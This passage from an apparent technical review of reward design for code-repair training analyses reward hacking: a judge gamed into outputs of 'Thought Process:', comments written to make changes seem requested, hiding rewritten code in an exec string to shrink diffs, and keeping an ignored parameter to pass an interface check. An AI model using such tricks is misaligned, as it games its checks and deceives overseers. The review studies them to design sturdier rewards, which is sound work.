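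Differential testing also has a loophole. DiffTestGen discards flaky tests, so if an edit made a function's output vary at random, the tool would discard the tests that reveal the problem. A safer rule for training would count unstable output as a difference whenever the old version's output was stable.

A model can also learn to game the classifier that judges intent. In one experiment in the review, a language model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. After training, 94% of the outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". A coding agent could similarly learn to write descriptions and comments that make any change sound requested. Showing the judge only the user's request and the observed results would remove much of that opportunity.

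An interface check can reward a change that is worse than an honest break. Consider a variant of edit D:

```python
def order_total(items, tax=0.2, tax_rate=0.2):
    total = 0.0
    for s in items:
        total += parse_price(s)
    return total * (1 + tax_rate)
```

The parameter `tax` is still there, so the checker reports a compatible addition, but the function now ignores it. The call `order_total(["10.00"], tax=0.1)` used to return 11.0 and now returns 12.0 without an error, whereas edit D would have raised one.

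A model can game diff size by compressing its code. Python's tokenizer treats a string as one token regardless of its length, so a model could put a whole rewritten function into a string, run it with `exec`, and add only a few tokens to the diff. None of the training studies reports this trick, and counting characters as well, as Zhong and colleagues do, would make the diff measure as large. A model is more likely to write dense code, such as a single nested expression in place of four clear lines.

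Zhu and colleagues added a complexity penalty to their reward to discourage complicated code directly, but it had the opposite effect. The average excess edit distance was 0.151 with the penalty and 0.050 without it, and the added complexity was 0.769 with it and 0.185 without. They suspect that the complexity score is too coarse for small repairs.

Their reward also keeps rising as a repair becomes smaller than the known one. Across their training methods, 8.5% of the correct repairs were smaller. Setting negative excess to zero would remove any incentive to shrink repairs below the known size, although the earlier labels provide no evidence that such small repairs are harmful.

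### Tests as a gate, diff size as a ranking

The signals fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. One option is to let tests decide whether an attempt earns anything, and use diff size only to rank the attempts that pass. Ke and colleagues tested this on short programs with the following reward:

- 0 if the repair fails the tests
- 1 if it passes, but too few attempts in its group do
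- 1 − β × σ(z) if it passes and enough of the group does

Here z is the size of the edit compared with the other correct attempts, in standard deviations. σ maps z to a number between 0 and 1, and β sets the maximum penalty. If β is below 1, every correct repair scores higher than every failed one.

Suppose a group contains edits A to D and all four pass the three tests. Ke and colleagues count changed lines. With β at 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the rewards are:

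| | Lines changed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 1 | 0.83 |
| Edit B (empty price gives 0.0) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Edit D (`tax` renamed) | 2 | 0.80 |
| Edit C (full rewrite) | 11 | 0.58 |
| Code returned untouched | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the reward that Zhu and colleagues used, this one ranks the harmless rewrite above doing nothing. It also gives the model something to learn from when every attempt in a group passes. Such groups become common as a model improves. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the share of groups with equal rewards grew from 44.7% to 51.4% because the model solved more tasks on all eight attempts.

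The ranking's weakness is that it relies on the gate's tests to catch broken behavior. Edit B ties with edit A because both change one line, and a short edit that breaks something untested can outrank a longer, safer one. Ke and colleagues report only pass rates and edit sizes, so their results don't show how often this happens.

Adding an interface check to the gate would stop edit D with almost no extra work. None of the training studies tested this, so the claim is an inference from how the check works. A simple gate would reject every correct attempt at a requested renaming, and the whole group would score zero. The gate should therefore allow any breaking change that the reference patch also makes. Without a reference patch, someone would have to list the permitted breaking changes, or the check could issue a warning without changing the reward. A gate would also give the model an incentive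 to keep the `tax` parameter but ignore it, so at least one test should call the function with each old parameter.

The tested alternative to a gate is to add or multiply the scores. This gives partial credit, which helps a weak model that rarely passes everything. But it also lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another, which is how untouched code could outscore a large but correct edit in Zhong and colleagues' training.

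### Where to spend the expensive comparison

Differential testing is too slow to run on every attempt, but it could run on a sample. Checking 5% of the attempts in the earlier calculation would take about 880 machine-hours and $140. Since GRPO compares the attempts within a group, the sample should consist of whole tasks, about 207 of the 4,141. Otherwise an attempt could score lower than others in its group only because it was tested and they weren't.

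A 5% sample is a weak deterrent, because a harmful shortcut would still be rewarded in 95% of the groups and the average penalty would be a twentieth of that under full checking. In the arithmetic experiments, as Gupta and Joshi summarize them, the model did not exploit a keyword that worked only half the time. This suggests that a loophole needn't be closed every time, but not that closing it one time in 20 is enough. None of these studies tested partial checking of this kind.

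Diff size could also be used to choose which repairs to compare. In the labels from Zhu and colleagues' study, 68% of the repairs that passed had an excess above zero, and these contained 97% of the contract drift. Comparing only these would cut the work by about a third at first, and by more as the model learned to make smaller edits. However, the model could learn to stay just below the limit. Checking a few small edits at random would show whether it had.

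When a training task includes a reference patch, comparing the old, reference and new code could replace the intent classifier. This would avoid the 8% false alarms from reading the request, but not the false alarms on valid alternatives to the reference. The comparison has not been tested as a reward.

Developers could instead use the comparison only to evaluate the finished model. A model can't learn to exploit a check that never affects its reward. Egashira and colleagues detected their collapses in a similar way, by scoring every answer with a correct checker as well as the broken one. Checking 400 edits with DiffTestGen would take about 106 machine-hours and $16. However, evaluation alone doesn't train the model to avoid unintended changes, and it may stop being an independent check if developers keep choosing the version of the model that scores best on it.

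The more errors the check makes, the more edits such an evaluation needs. Suppose training halves the share of edits with an unintended change from 5% to 2.5%, and each edit shows one difference to judge. With an error-free check, about 440 edits before training and 440 after would be just enough to distinguish the two rates at the usual 95% level. With Testora's error rates, the share of flagged edits would fall only from 10.6% to 9.3%, because most warnings in both cases would be false alarms. Detecting that drop would take about 4,000 edits before training and 4,000 after, and over 2,000 machine-hours in total. Having people inspect the flagged edits would reduce the number of edits needed, and each set of 440 would have only about 40 or 50 warnings to inspect.
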